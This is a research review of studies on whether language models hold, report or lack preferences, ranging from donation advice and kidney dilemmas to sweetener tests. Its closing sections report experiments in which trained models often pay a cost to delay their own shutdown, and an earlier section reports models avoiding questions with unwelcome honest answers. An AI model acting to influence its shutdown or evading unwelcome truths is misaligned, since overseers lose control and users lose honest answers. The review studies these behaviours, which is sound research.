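A refusal may itself express a preference. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 entities that could receive donations. They then asked in separate prompts which of two entities a user should donate to. The models had to begin their answers with a statement of compliance, which largely suppressed refusals. Their advice closely followed their preferences (rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98), so suppressing refusals did not make the choices arbitrary.

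Next, they removed the opening statement and counted how many attempts each model needed before it gave a valid answer, up to 100. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they liked less, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

The models' reasons for refusing also varied. Three models called the choice a personal decision in 51–61% of refusals about the quarter of entities they liked least, and in 96–99% of refusals about the quarter they liked most. They claimed neutrality mostly about entities they disliked, in 27–30% of refusals for the least-liked quarter and 1–2% for the most-liked. A fourth model claimed neutrality about equally often whatever the entity.

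This is good evidence against reading every refusal as a lack of preference, but it doesn't show that dislike causes refusals. Models may have learned both to rate controversial entities lower and to avoid giving advice about them.

Slama and colleagues also found that refusals increased disproportionately when a model disliked both entities. They inferred this from a regression term that multiplies the two ratings. The product is positive when both ratings are above average or both are below, and negative otherwise. Its coefficient would therefore also be positive if models refused more often when the entities were closely matched, as one would expect from indecision. Adding the distance between the ratings as a separate predictor would help distinguish the two explanations.

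### Having to do the chosen task

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models pick one of two tasks, with no option to decline, and then start on it. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. At the same length of output, they usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

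In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly every model most preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of text models write when they can write anything. The models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. These questions scored an average of 310 Elo points lower than otherwise similar ones, which means a model would pick one over a similar question about 14% of the time.

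Requiring models to do the task they pick answers the objection that their choices have no consequences, but it doesn't show whether they wanted to do either task. A model that would rather not sort any words can only choose the shorter list, which may be the closest it can get to declining. Wang and colleagues describe models as avoiding unwelcome truths by saying nothing, but in the experiment, models that avoided one question always had to answer the other.

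Many of the choices also depended on the order in which the options appeared. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, more capable models were no longer significantly more coherent in choosing between professional tasks. The researchers prefer the full results because inconsistent choices are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but letting models decline to choose might have shown why the excluded ones picked by position.

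### A true report or a trained phrase

When a model says that it has no preferences, it may be right, or it may be repeating a phrase from training while having preferences that forced choice can reveal. The match between models' preferences and their donation advice favours the second explanation, as does the success of forced-choice rankings in predicting new choices.

Asking the model doesn't settle which reading is correct. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly asked researchers to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, thinks Claude Opus 4.7 was right to say that its reports could not be trusted. But training could produce these warnings as easily as it produces denials of preferences.

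The best evidence for the first reading comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, which also tested whether its seven models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of other models then compared the texts without seeing the outcomes.

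| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could write better and that the judges noticed. The last shows that the models didn't ignore the outcomes, though they may have responded to signs of harm because of their safety training. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference.

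On a reading test, Slama and colleagues found that two models were slightly more accurate when correct answers would earn money for entities they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no effect. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares models' reports of their motivation for different tasks with their choices, effort and performance. Agreement between the reports and the behavior would be weaker evidence of motivation, because a model's report that it likes a task may only reflect a prediction that it will do the task well.

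The null result suggests that forced choices don't reveal desires like a person's, but the models may still rank the options, just as a judge at a dog show can rank the dogs without caring which one wins. A model that says it has no preferences could therefore be right if "preference" means a motive, but wrong if it means a pattern of choice.

Neither reading settles whether the ranking is complete. A researcher could take a model that denies having preferences and force it to choose, first between options that are far apart and then between closely matched ones. If it chose consistently in the first case and according to the options' position in the second, its denial would be wrong about the distant pairs but could be right about the close ones.

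## Whether language models hesitate where people do

Language models often answer "equal" or "it depends" when they compare abstract values such as privacy and creativity. Researchers have also tested whether models express indecision in concrete dilemmas that make people hesitate, such as who should get a kidney. Reporting its own indecision and detecting someone else's are separate skills for a model. A model that picks a patient every time could still detect that a person's stated preferences leave two options unranked.

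### When people leave a kidney to a coin

The human baseline comes from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), which asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, number of dependent children and daily drinks before diagnosis. In the first experiment, 60 people had to pick a patient in each of 15 dilemmas, and another 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

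People who could flip a coin did so in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. If they had flipped only when the patients seemed equal to them, forcing a choice should have split those answers about evenly. If each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, the more popular patient gets 77% of the votes, but people who had to choose gave that patient 83%. Assuming the two groups had similar tastes, about 71% of the flips would have gone to the more popular patient under forced choice. McElfresh and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a coin flip means a tie. Their significance test treats the 15 answers from each person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

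Choosing to flip a coin doesn't necessarily mean that someone's preferences are incomplete, either. In one dilemma, 35 of 62 people chose the coin, yet 54 of the 60 people who had to choose a patient picked the same one. McElfresh and colleagues say that most people would rather flip a coin when two patients are identical except that one has one drink fewer. Someone who can't decide how to weigh drinking against age can still rank that pair, because the lighter drinker is at least as good a choice whatever the weights. The people who flipped probably thought that one drink was too small a difference to decide who lives, or that a coin was fairer.

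They may also have wanted to avoid responsibility. Unlike people who pay to randomize, they gave up nothing by choosing the coin, so some may have been indifferent.

### Five candidate causes of indecision

In a second experiment, 132 people each faced 40 random pairs of patients with the coin on offer. All but 26 used it at least once. McElfresh and colleagues then fitted several models to each of the remaining 106 people. Each model assigns a score S to each of the three responses, and the person gives a response with probability

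P(response) = exp(S of that response) / sum of exp(S) over all three.

In the closeness model, for example, the scores are u(A) − u(B) for patient A, u(B) − u(A) for patient B, and a fixed threshold λ for the coin. With λ = 1, someone who values the patients equally flips the coin 58% of the time. If u(A) is 2 higher than u(B), she picks A 72% of the time and flips the coin 27% of the time.

| Suggested cause | She tends to flip when | Best fit for |
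|---|---|---|
| Closeness | the patients differ little in value | 29 people |
| Distance | the patients differ greatly in value | 11 |
| Two appealing options | both patients are above a threshold | 22 |
| Two unappealing options | both patients are below a threshold | 8 |
| Conflict | neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network fitted 30 others best, but it doesn't explain why they flipped. The remaining six were closest to a standard choice model or to random answers.

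No single cause of indecision fits everyone, and the evidence for any particular cause is weak. The researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers per person and tested it on the other 20. The closeness model typically gave the actual answers a probability of about 43%, compared with 44% and 41% for the two models based on how appealing the patients are, and 33% for random guessing.

The zero for conflict is not strong evidence against incomplete preferences, because the conflict model is very strict. It lets a person rank two patients reliably only if one is at least as good as the other on every feature, as if she found every possible weight reasonable. The woman with the two job offers would give up a little free time for a large enough rise in pay, but the conflict model would wrongly predict that she hesitates. None of the five models represents someone who finds only a moderate range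 of weights reasonable.

McElfresh and colleagues assume that preferences are complete, meaning that a person always responds with A, B or indecision, and they use the symbol for indifference to denote indecision. They also give each person a single utility function. Their models can therefore describe why someone with a complete valuation might decline to act on it, but they can't represent someone who lacks one.

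### Nine language models and the same patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 of these dilemmas to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model worked through the dilemmas 60 times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

When the models had to pick a patient, they nearly always made the same choice. The eight models with published figures departed from their own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6% of their answers, whereas people went against the majority in 17% of theirs. This contrast is weak evidence about hesitation, because the human figure comes from different people answering once each, and they could disagree even if each of them were certain. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that users would query a single deployed model many times. That is a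 reason to care how much the model's answers vary, but it doesn't make the variation a measure of doubt.

Offering a coin flip tests more directly whether a model reports its own indecision. Most models rarely or never chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people did. It was also the least stable model, since its usual choice changed in 5 of the 14 dilemmas when the researchers described the patients in the opposite order.

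Dickerson and colleagues also tried four other wordings in place of the coin:

- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The models still rarely expressed indecision, although the wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. This makes it less likely that the models were only avoiding a coin toss for a kidney. But none of the options means "I can't rank these patients". Two patients can both deserve a kidney even if one deserves it more, and being unable to weigh youth against dependent children is no reason to call the patients similar. The low rates therefore leave open whether the models would have reported being unable to rank the patients if they had been given that option.

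Some models chose inconsistently but did not use the coin-flip option to signal indecision. Gemini 1.5 Pro split its choices almost evenly between two patients who differed only in whether they had one or two dependents. At temperatures of 0 and 2, it never chose to flip a coin in any dilemma, but its forced choices between these two patients still split 50–50 and 40–60. Counting only coin flips would miss this indecision.

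The conversation history may also have hidden some indecision, because a model may be more likely to make a firm choice after a series of firm choices in the same conversation. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose to flip a coin in two dilemmas where the patients differed only in how much they drank. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so in one such dilemma. People were also especially willing to flip a coin over a small difference in drinking.

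In a separate task without a coin, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B chose whichever patient was labeled "A" when one was young and drank often and the other was old and rarely drank, with both in the same state of health. This also happened only in fresh conversations. A model that firmly ranked age against drinking would have chosen the same patient under either label.

The published tables probably contain a clerical error that makes six models appear to waver. In the tables, these models appear to reverse their choices in two dilemmas, one between patients who have one and two drinks a day and one about dependents, when the temperature changes from 1 to either 0 or 2. Swapping the rows for these two dilemmas at temperatures 0 and 2 removes all of these reversals. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also chose the coin almost every time at a temperature of 2, but this is not evidence of indecision because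 much of their text at that temperature was gibberish.

Developers have since released successors to all nine models. Huang's free-text study of moral dilemmas suggests that more recent models remained decisive, though it used different dilemmas and a different prompt from the kidney study.

### Predicting when a person will flip

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open-weight models on people's decisions, using 30 answers from each of McElfresh and colleagues' 132 participants, or 3,960 in total. The models then predicted each person's other 10 answers. When the coin was among the options, training raised accuracy from 41–46% to 56–66%. None of the models chose the coin before training, but all of them often did afterwards.

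In more than 60% of the cases where a trained model flipped a coin, the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. Random flipping could produce similar figures. If people flip 30% of the time and a model flips at random 25% of the time, the person will have picked a patient in 70% of the cases where the model flips, and the model will miss 75% of the human flips. The training may therefore have taught the models roughly how often people flip but little about when.

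That may have been all the models could learn, because they saw descriptions of the patients but not who was answering, and two people can react differently to the same pair. In another test, Dickerson and colleagues showed eight untrained models 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. With the coin available, the models were right 43% to 54% of the time, barely better than without the examples. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 76%, and a decision tree 71%.

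A person's past decisions thus contain useful information that the language models didn't use. These accuracy figures combine choices between patients with coin flips, so they don't show how well the simpler methods predicted indecision. The fine-tuning results are likewise limited evidence about a model's own indecision, because a model trained to imitate people who flip coins will produce coin flips whether or not it has a gap in any ranking of its own.

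### Recognizing what someone's preferences leave open

Noticing that someone's stated preferences don't settle a question requires only logic, whereas predicting a flip means guessing at her hidden reasons. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested the logical task on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B.

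Suppose someone ranks four dishes from best to worst: soup, salad, bread, cheese. Would she rather have soup and cheese, or salad and bread? If the dishes are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1 to her, salad and bread win by 17 to 11. If they are worth 10, 4, 3 and 2, soup and cheese win by 12 to 7. Her ranking allows both, so the right answer is that we can't tell. By contrast, soup and bread beat salad and cheese, because she ranks soup above salad and bread above cheese.

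Hosseini and colleagues found that all four models almost always answered the open questions as if they had a definite answer. The models used a lexicographic rule, choosing the bundle with the best single item and comparing the next-best items only to break a tie. In the example, that means choosing soup and cheese. Every model followed the rule in at least 80% of cases for every kind of preference list, and did so even when the chosen bundle had one item and the other had 20. In a rerun with 60 open comparisons, no response from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS 120B stated that the answer was unknown, at temperature 0 or 1.

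An answer might reasonably state an assumption, such as "assuming she cares most about her favourite dish, she would choose soup and cheese". Counting such answers as correct raised accuracy by at most 17 percentage points. In 70% to 100% of cases, the models applied the rule without mentioning an assumption. Letting them write code made no difference on these questions, because they built the rule into their programs.

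Some models followed similar priorities in their own choices about kidneys. Both DeepSeek models ranked every younger patient above every older one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B ranked every rare drinker above every frequent drinker. A strict order of priorities settles almost every conflict between features, so a model that follows one has little reason to be undecided. But the two studies used largely different models and tasks, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

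The person who ranked the dishes may know exactly which meal she wants, even if a model can't tell from what she has said. Hosseini and colleagues measured whether a model notices when it lacks the information to answer. A model must be able to do this to detect another person's indecision, but this ability isn't sufficient. A researcher could go further by telling the model that she has compared the two meals and finds neither one better, but doesn't find them equally good either. The correct answer would then be that she has no ranking of the two meals, and "not enough information" would be wrong.

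### Opposite mistakes about unranked pairs

The models did not all fail in the same direction on a second task. Hosseini and colleagues gave them a long list of one person's pairwise preferences, such as "a over b" and "b over c", and asked whether she preferred one item to another. The answer follows by transitivity if a chain of statements connects the two items, but if no chain runs in either direction, the statements leave the pair unranked.

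Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer for unranked pairs. They sometimes counted how many other items each one beat, or decided that the question contained an error. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B often stopped searching too early and called a pair incomparable when a chain connected the two items, which partly explains why they did well on the unranked pairs. A program that always answered "incomparable" would score 100% on those pairs and zero on the rest, so a high rate of correct abstention is evidence that a model can recognize incomparable pairs only if it also answers the questions that have an answer.

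Hosseini and colleagues separately tested prompts that offered "there is not enough information to decide" as one of several answers. Including this option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize unranked pairs, but it biased Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward that answer, which the model chose even when the statements settled the question.

The models also made mistakes with ordinary incomplete lists. In one task, a person had ranked only some of the items, and the models were asked which of two unlisted items she preferred, "if known". GPT-5.2 correctly said that this was unknown in 43% of cases with 50 items and in every case with 200. GPT-OSS 120B did so in every case with 50 items but in only 22% with 200. The length of the list doesn't affect the correct answer, so neither model seems to have a reliable grasp of the problem.

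The models did worst when they had to leave part of a ranking open. Hosseini and colleagues asked them to rank four items, two of which were missing from the person's list, so the correct response was to rank only the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B never did this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did it in at most 20% of cases. The models most often ranked all four items. Asking for a ranking of four items may have encouraged this, but a model asked to summarize incomplete preferences may still fill the gaps with invented ones.

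### Playing a user who has no preference

Even if a model correctly identifies that someone has no preference, it may not choose as that person would. Researchers and companies sometimes use language models to simulate people by describing a person in the prompt and recording what the model chooses. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a simulation can represent somebody who doesn't care.

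In a typical example, the model plays a user who either likes or dislikes risk and has to choose between a vivid orange phone case and a muted grey one. The prompt says nothing about colour, gives the user a colour preference, or states that the user has "no consistent leaning". Ren and colleagues compared the choices of the bold and cautious versions of the same user. With two options, their measure comes down to

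S = |P(orange, if the user likes risk) − P(orange, if the user dislikes risk)|.

An S above 0.15 counted as a shift. A user with no colour preference doesn't have to choose each case half the time. But if the model picks orange 60% of the time for the bold user and 40% for the cautious one, S is 0.2, and the user's attitude to risk has affected a choice it shouldn't affect.

Across 477 simulated settings, a stated colour preference reduced these shifts to between 0% and 3.6% of settings in five open-weight models. When the prompt said that the user had no preference, shifts remained in 38% to 76% of settings, nearly always in the same direction as when the prompt didn't mention colour. Another 160 questions, which also covered other traits, gave similar results. For a choice between equally vivid reds and blues, though, two models showed almost no shifts and two others shifted on more than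 four-fifths of the questions. The researchers also tested eight commercial models, but only with the second trait left unmentioned, so the results don't show how those models respond when the user is said to have no preference.

When asked, the models accurately reported that the user had no colour preference, but their choices still depended on the user's attitude to risk. In simulated investment decisions, irrelevant colour labels on the brochures changed the estimated effect of a user's attitude to risk by 25.5 percentage points.

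A shift doesn't contradict indifference, because someone who doesn't care about colour can choose a phone case for any reason, including one connected with her love of risk. The shifts matter mainly to an experimenter who wants to change one trait and hold the others fixed. The phrase "no consistent leaning" also fits a user who can't rank the colours, so the simulation doesn't distinguish her from an indifferent user.

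## Sweetener and deferral designs applied to language models

If a researcher asks a language model whether it can rank two options, the answer depends heavily on the wording of the question and on the model's training. In a sweetener test, the researcher instead improves one option in steps, makes the model choose at each step, and looks at how its choices change.

### Four curves for an improving option

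Suppose a researcher offers a choice between job A, which scores (60, 40), and job B, which scores (40, 60), and changes both of A's scores by the same amount, from −12 to +12 points in steps of 4. The table shows how often each of four kinds of chooser picks A.

| Chooser | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking, weight 0.5 on pay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
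| Incomplete ranking, weights 0.3 to 0.7, picks at random when unsure | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Complete ranking with noise | 8% | 17% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 83% | 92% |
| No stable ranking | 10% | 40% | 20% | 70% | 50% | 90% | 80% |

The first chooser is indifferent at one step, so her curve jumps there. The second can't rank the jobs at three steps, which produces a plateau. In the third row, A's share is 1/(1 + exp(−s/5)), where s is the number of points added, so it rises smoothly. The last row is an example of a curve with reversals, in which a better version of A is sometimes chosen less often than a worse one.

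A gap produces a plateau only if the chooser varies her picks. If she takes B whenever she is unsure, her curve jumps from 0% at +4 to 100% at +8, much like the curve of someone who has a complete ranking and cares more about free time.

Position bias can also produce a plateau. Suppose a language model has a complete ranking that weighs pay and free time equally, but being listed first adds 6 points to an option's score. At temperature 0, the model takes whichever job is listed first at −4, 0 and +4, so averaging over the two orders gives 50% at all three steps, as in the second row. The researcher can distinguish position bias from a gap by offering A with 4 extra points against plain A. The biased model still takes whichever is listed first, while a chooser with a gap takes the better A in both orders.

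### A hundred ladders of outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran an experiment close to this one. They took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. In one example from the slides, the middle step is "A human is happy for ten minutes". At the bottom, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and at the top, a happiness more intense than any before.

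Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. They posed each pair as a forced choice 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order. The 16 configurations they tested include several models run both with and without reasoning before answering.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. For each ladder and fixed alternative, Ajayi and colleagues plotted how often each of the seven steps beat the alternative, which gave 3,000 curves per configuration. A curve passed their main test if it never fell from one step to the next. On average, 59.5% passed, and the best configuration, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. They conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

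The models did respond to the improvements. For 95% of the ladders, a step's position helped predict choices left out of the fitting. Some of the dips may not be signs of incoherence.

The slides call any fall in win rate a preference cycle, which is too strong. If the win rate falls from 100% for the worse version to 60% for the better one, the model still usually prefers both versions to the alternative. A cycle of majorities requires the worse version to usually beat the alternative and the better version to usually lose to it.

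Wording may also cause some dips. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese open-weight model, compared the happiness ladder with saving the alligator, its curve fell twice, once between the third and fourth steps. The third step describes a mild happiness at some length, while the fourth is a short sentence. The style changes at the fourth step in every ladder because that step comes from the original list and Opus 4.6 drafted the others. Rewriting the fourth step to match the others would show whether the change in style matters.

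Ajayi and colleagues screened the ladders fairly leniently. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Of 146 candidate ladders, 9 passed at all six steps, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. They kept the inconclusive ladders unless those failed another check, so at most 9 of the final 100 had passed at every step. They acknowledge that a model may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

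They do not discuss incomparability, although they cite Hare's *Take the Sugar*, which is about options an agent can't rank, for the idea of improving an option. Their test treats every fall as a failure of coherence, so it matters how an agent with incomplete preferences would score.

### How often a flat curve passes

Suppose a model can't rank any of the seven steps against the alternative and picks each option with a probability of 50%. If the 20 answers at each step are independent, the recorded win rate will fall by chance from one step to the next at least once in all but about 1 in 560 curves.

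A model with a complete ranking but noisy answers would also fail the test often. Ajayi and colleagues give win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% as an example of a passing curve. If those were a model's true rates, 20 independent answers per step would produce a passing curve only about 40% of the time.

But at temperature 0 the answers are far from independent. Ten repetitions of one prompt mostly give the same answer, though servers can introduce small variations. The 20 answers therefore provide little more information than two, one for each order, and the win rate is usually 0%, 50% or 100%. So if a model can't rank the options, how often it passes depends on how it picks between them.

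| How the model picks at every step | Chance that the curve passes |
|---|---|
| A separate coin toss for each of the 20 answers | 0.18% |
| A coin toss for each order, with the answer repeated ten times | 3.1% |
| Always the option listed first | 100% |
| Always the fixed alternative | 100% |

The scoring of ties may also explain the worst result, which came from the base version of GLM-4.5, a model with no chat training. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, although 87.4% rose significantly. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from its token probabilities, which hardly ever tie exactly. Tiny dips that rounding would hide in the other models' win rates may therefore have counted against it.

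Opus 4.6 had the opposite advantage. Its average win rate barely changed between the bottom and the top of the ladders, but this long plateau is better explained by consistent choices than by incompleteness. Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates in single comparisons were mostly near 0% or 100%, and such win rates can produce a flat average. For example, if all seven versions of an outcome always beat 15 of the alternatives and always lose to the other 15, the average is 50% at every step, while each single curve stays at 0% or 100%. Such curves pass automatically, because no improvement was large enough to change a choice.

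They also tested whether each curve rose significantly. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58% of its curves rose significantly, the lowest share of any configuration. The same pattern makes the effect of reasoning harder to interpret.

| Model | Curves that never fell, without and with reasoning | Curves that rose significantly, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
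| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% and 58.2% | 86.1% and 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% and 74.3% | 82.3% and 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% and 58.6% | 77.2% and 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% and 80.1% | 63.5% and 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% and 74.0% | 89.6% and 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% and 70.7% | 79.1% and 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models and lowered it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more than model size, since GPT-5.4 nano with reasoning beat the full GPT-5.4 without it. But the share of rising curves fell in all six models. Reasoning may have raised pass rates partly by fixing more comparisons at 0% or 100% at every step. Recalculating the pass rates without these constant curves would show how much of the improvement they explain.

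The differences between topics are harder to interpret. Without reasoning, the pass rate was lowest for personal freedom (38%) and religion (40%) and highest for life and species (68%). With reasoning, the figures were 39%, 43% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data, and argue that noise would have spread the failures evenly across topics. But noise causes more failures when options are close in value, which may be more common in some topics than in others. These topics also had few ladders (one for religion, three for personal freedom and four for life and species), so one badly worded ladder could give a topic the lowest pass rate.

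Researchers could use the same data to look for incompleteness. They would look for three neighbouring steps that a model ranks correctly in both orders, but that each split 50–50 against the same alternative. A fixed position bonus can't produce this pattern. For the model to rank neighbouring steps correctly in both orders, their values must differ by more than the bonus, so the top and bottom steps differ by more than twice the bonus. At least one of the three must then differ from the alternative by more than the bonus, and so win or lose in both orders. A bonus that grows when the options are unlike could still produce the pattern, just as a variable threshold can in people.

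### Training agents to lack a preference

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to create gaps in an agent's preferences rather than look for them. They are motivated by theorems according to which agents with complete preferences often have a reason to cause or prevent their own shutdown. They want an agent that has no preference between courses of events in which it is shut down at different times, but still has preferences between those in which it is shut down at the same time.

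They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Under this definition, as under Ok and Tserenjigmid's rule for repeated choices, even a rare slip counts as a lack of preference.

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button delayed the end of the run. Each agent played the same grid 64 times in a row, and its reward for a coin of value c was

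λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, N is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected at that length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and 8 of the first 10 runs were long. In the eleventh run, the formula multiplies the reward by 0.73 if the agent makes the run long and by 1.37 if it makes the run short. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect the most valuable coins available.

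To measure the lack of preference, they use the entropy of the agent's choices of length,

−Σ p × log₂(p),

where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, the entropy is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90-10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Their agents averaged 0.99, compared with 0.20 for agents trained with an ordinary reward. They collected 90% of the coins available at the chosen length, compared with 94%.

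High entropy doesn't distinguish a gap from indifference, so Thornley and colleagues also make a sweetener argument. On one grid, agents chose a long run with a 2-point coin over a long run with a 1-point coin, but chose at random between the 2-point long run and a short run with a 1-point coin. On another grid, agents chose at random between a long run and a short run, each with a 1-point coin. Together, these choices form the small-improvement pattern, but each grid had its own agents, as Thornley and colleagues acknowledge, so no single agent showed the whole pattern.

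A further test, which comes close to a sweetener curve, varied the value of one coin and kept the other at 1 point. Entropy stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, which means agents chose each length at least 11% of the time. The plateau is very wide, but each point again comes from separately trained agents, and the sweetener was part of their training.

### The same training in language models

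Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They later found that the order of the options had partly driven their results, and the paper's October 2026 update reports a rerun with four open-weight models. In a typical prompt, the model has to summarize a legal case and can choose when it will be shut down. If it is shut down after 60,000 timesteps, it can deliver a brief that scores 3 or 1. If it is shut down after 100,000, it can deliver one that scores 6 or 4.

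On types of task absent from the training data, the trained models had an average entropy of 0.65 to 0.88. A fair coin would score about 0.90 rather than 1, because the estimate uses only eight answers per prompt. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.02 to 0.06, and models with no extra training scored 0.03 to 0.23. The training therefore caused the random choice between lengths. Measuring entropy within a single order of the options lowered it by at most 0.06, so the position of the options explains little of the randomness.

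The trained models also nearly always delivered the stronger version of the work. This is closer to the small-improvement pattern than the grid results are, because the same model mixes between lengths and ranks the outcomes within each length. A direct test would offer the short brief that scores 3 against the long one that scores 4, and then against the long one that scores 6. A model would show the full pattern if it split evenly in both choices and preferred the 6 to the 4.

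Lacking a preference can lower a model's average score without lowering its result on the usual measure of performance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that Cullen and colleagues' (2026) measure judges performance relative to the length the agent has chosen. A model that splits evenly between the briefs scoring 3 and 6 gets full marks but averages only 4.5.

Cullen and colleagues then tested whether models would accept lower scores to influence when they are shut down. In one prompt, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. Writing a script raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75% but lowers the score by 2 points in either case. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5. An agent with the intended preferences should still decline, because the script lowers its score whether shutdown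 is early or late, and it has no preference between the two times.

| Model | Paid, after ordinary training | Paid, after training to mix | Same training, smaller gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 71.2% |

The training reduced payment in every model, but on the main test all four still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers. The models' lack of preference between guaranteed outcomes carried over only partly to choices between lotteries.

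Payment could also have fallen because training made the models more random in general, pulling every choice towards 50%, but *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives two good reasons to doubt this. First, the trained models still took the action at least 95% of the time, after rounding, when it raised a score without lowering another. Second, when the gain was small, two models paid less than half the time (Granite only just), which a pull towards 50% can't explain. The other two still paid more than 70% of the time, so for them the evidence comes mainly from the controls. Raising the temperature of an untrained Qwen model to 1.6 changed how often it paid by at most about 2 percentage points, but no temperature made it as random as training did, so the comparison is incomplete.

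### Counterparts of deferral, coin tosses, defaults and response times

The option to leave a conversation is the closest thing a model has to deferral. The models in Ensign and colleagues' study had this option, but they gave up nothing by leaving and were not postponing a choice between two options. A closer copy of Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment would let a model either commit at once to A+ or B+, or keep plain A and B open and choose in a later message. A model's weights stay the same between messages, so if the conversation adds no information, changing tastes would be a less likely reason for giving up the sweetener than they are in people. The researcher should first check that the model chooses A+ over A, since otherwise the sweetener may not matter to it. Even then, training that rewards caution could make a model postpone whatever the options are.

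To adapt paid randomization to models, a researcher could give the model a tool that draws a random number, and offer slightly worse versions of both jobs if it uses the tool. Dickerson and colleagues let models flip a coin to decide who gets a kidney, but flipping it didn't make either option worse. At temperature 0, the tool would be the model's only deliberate source of chance. At higher temperatures, sampling already randomizes the answer without making the jobs worse, though the model doesn't control the odds precisely. The shutdown prompts do require models to give something up to change the odds of a lottery, but doing so raises their expected score. A model that accepts this trade may be maximizing its score without having any preference for randomizing.

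A pre-selected option could serve as the status quo. The prompt would state that a random draw had assigned job A to the model, then offer to exchange it for A+ in one conversation and for B+ in another. An agent with inertia and a preferential gap between the two jobs would accept A+ and refuse B+. The assigned job would need to be listed first in only half of the prompts, so that position bias isn't mistaken for inertia. A model trained to follow instructions might also assume that the user wants it to keep the default. Mentioning the random draw should make this less likely, and a choice between A and B+ with neither assigned would provide a comparison.

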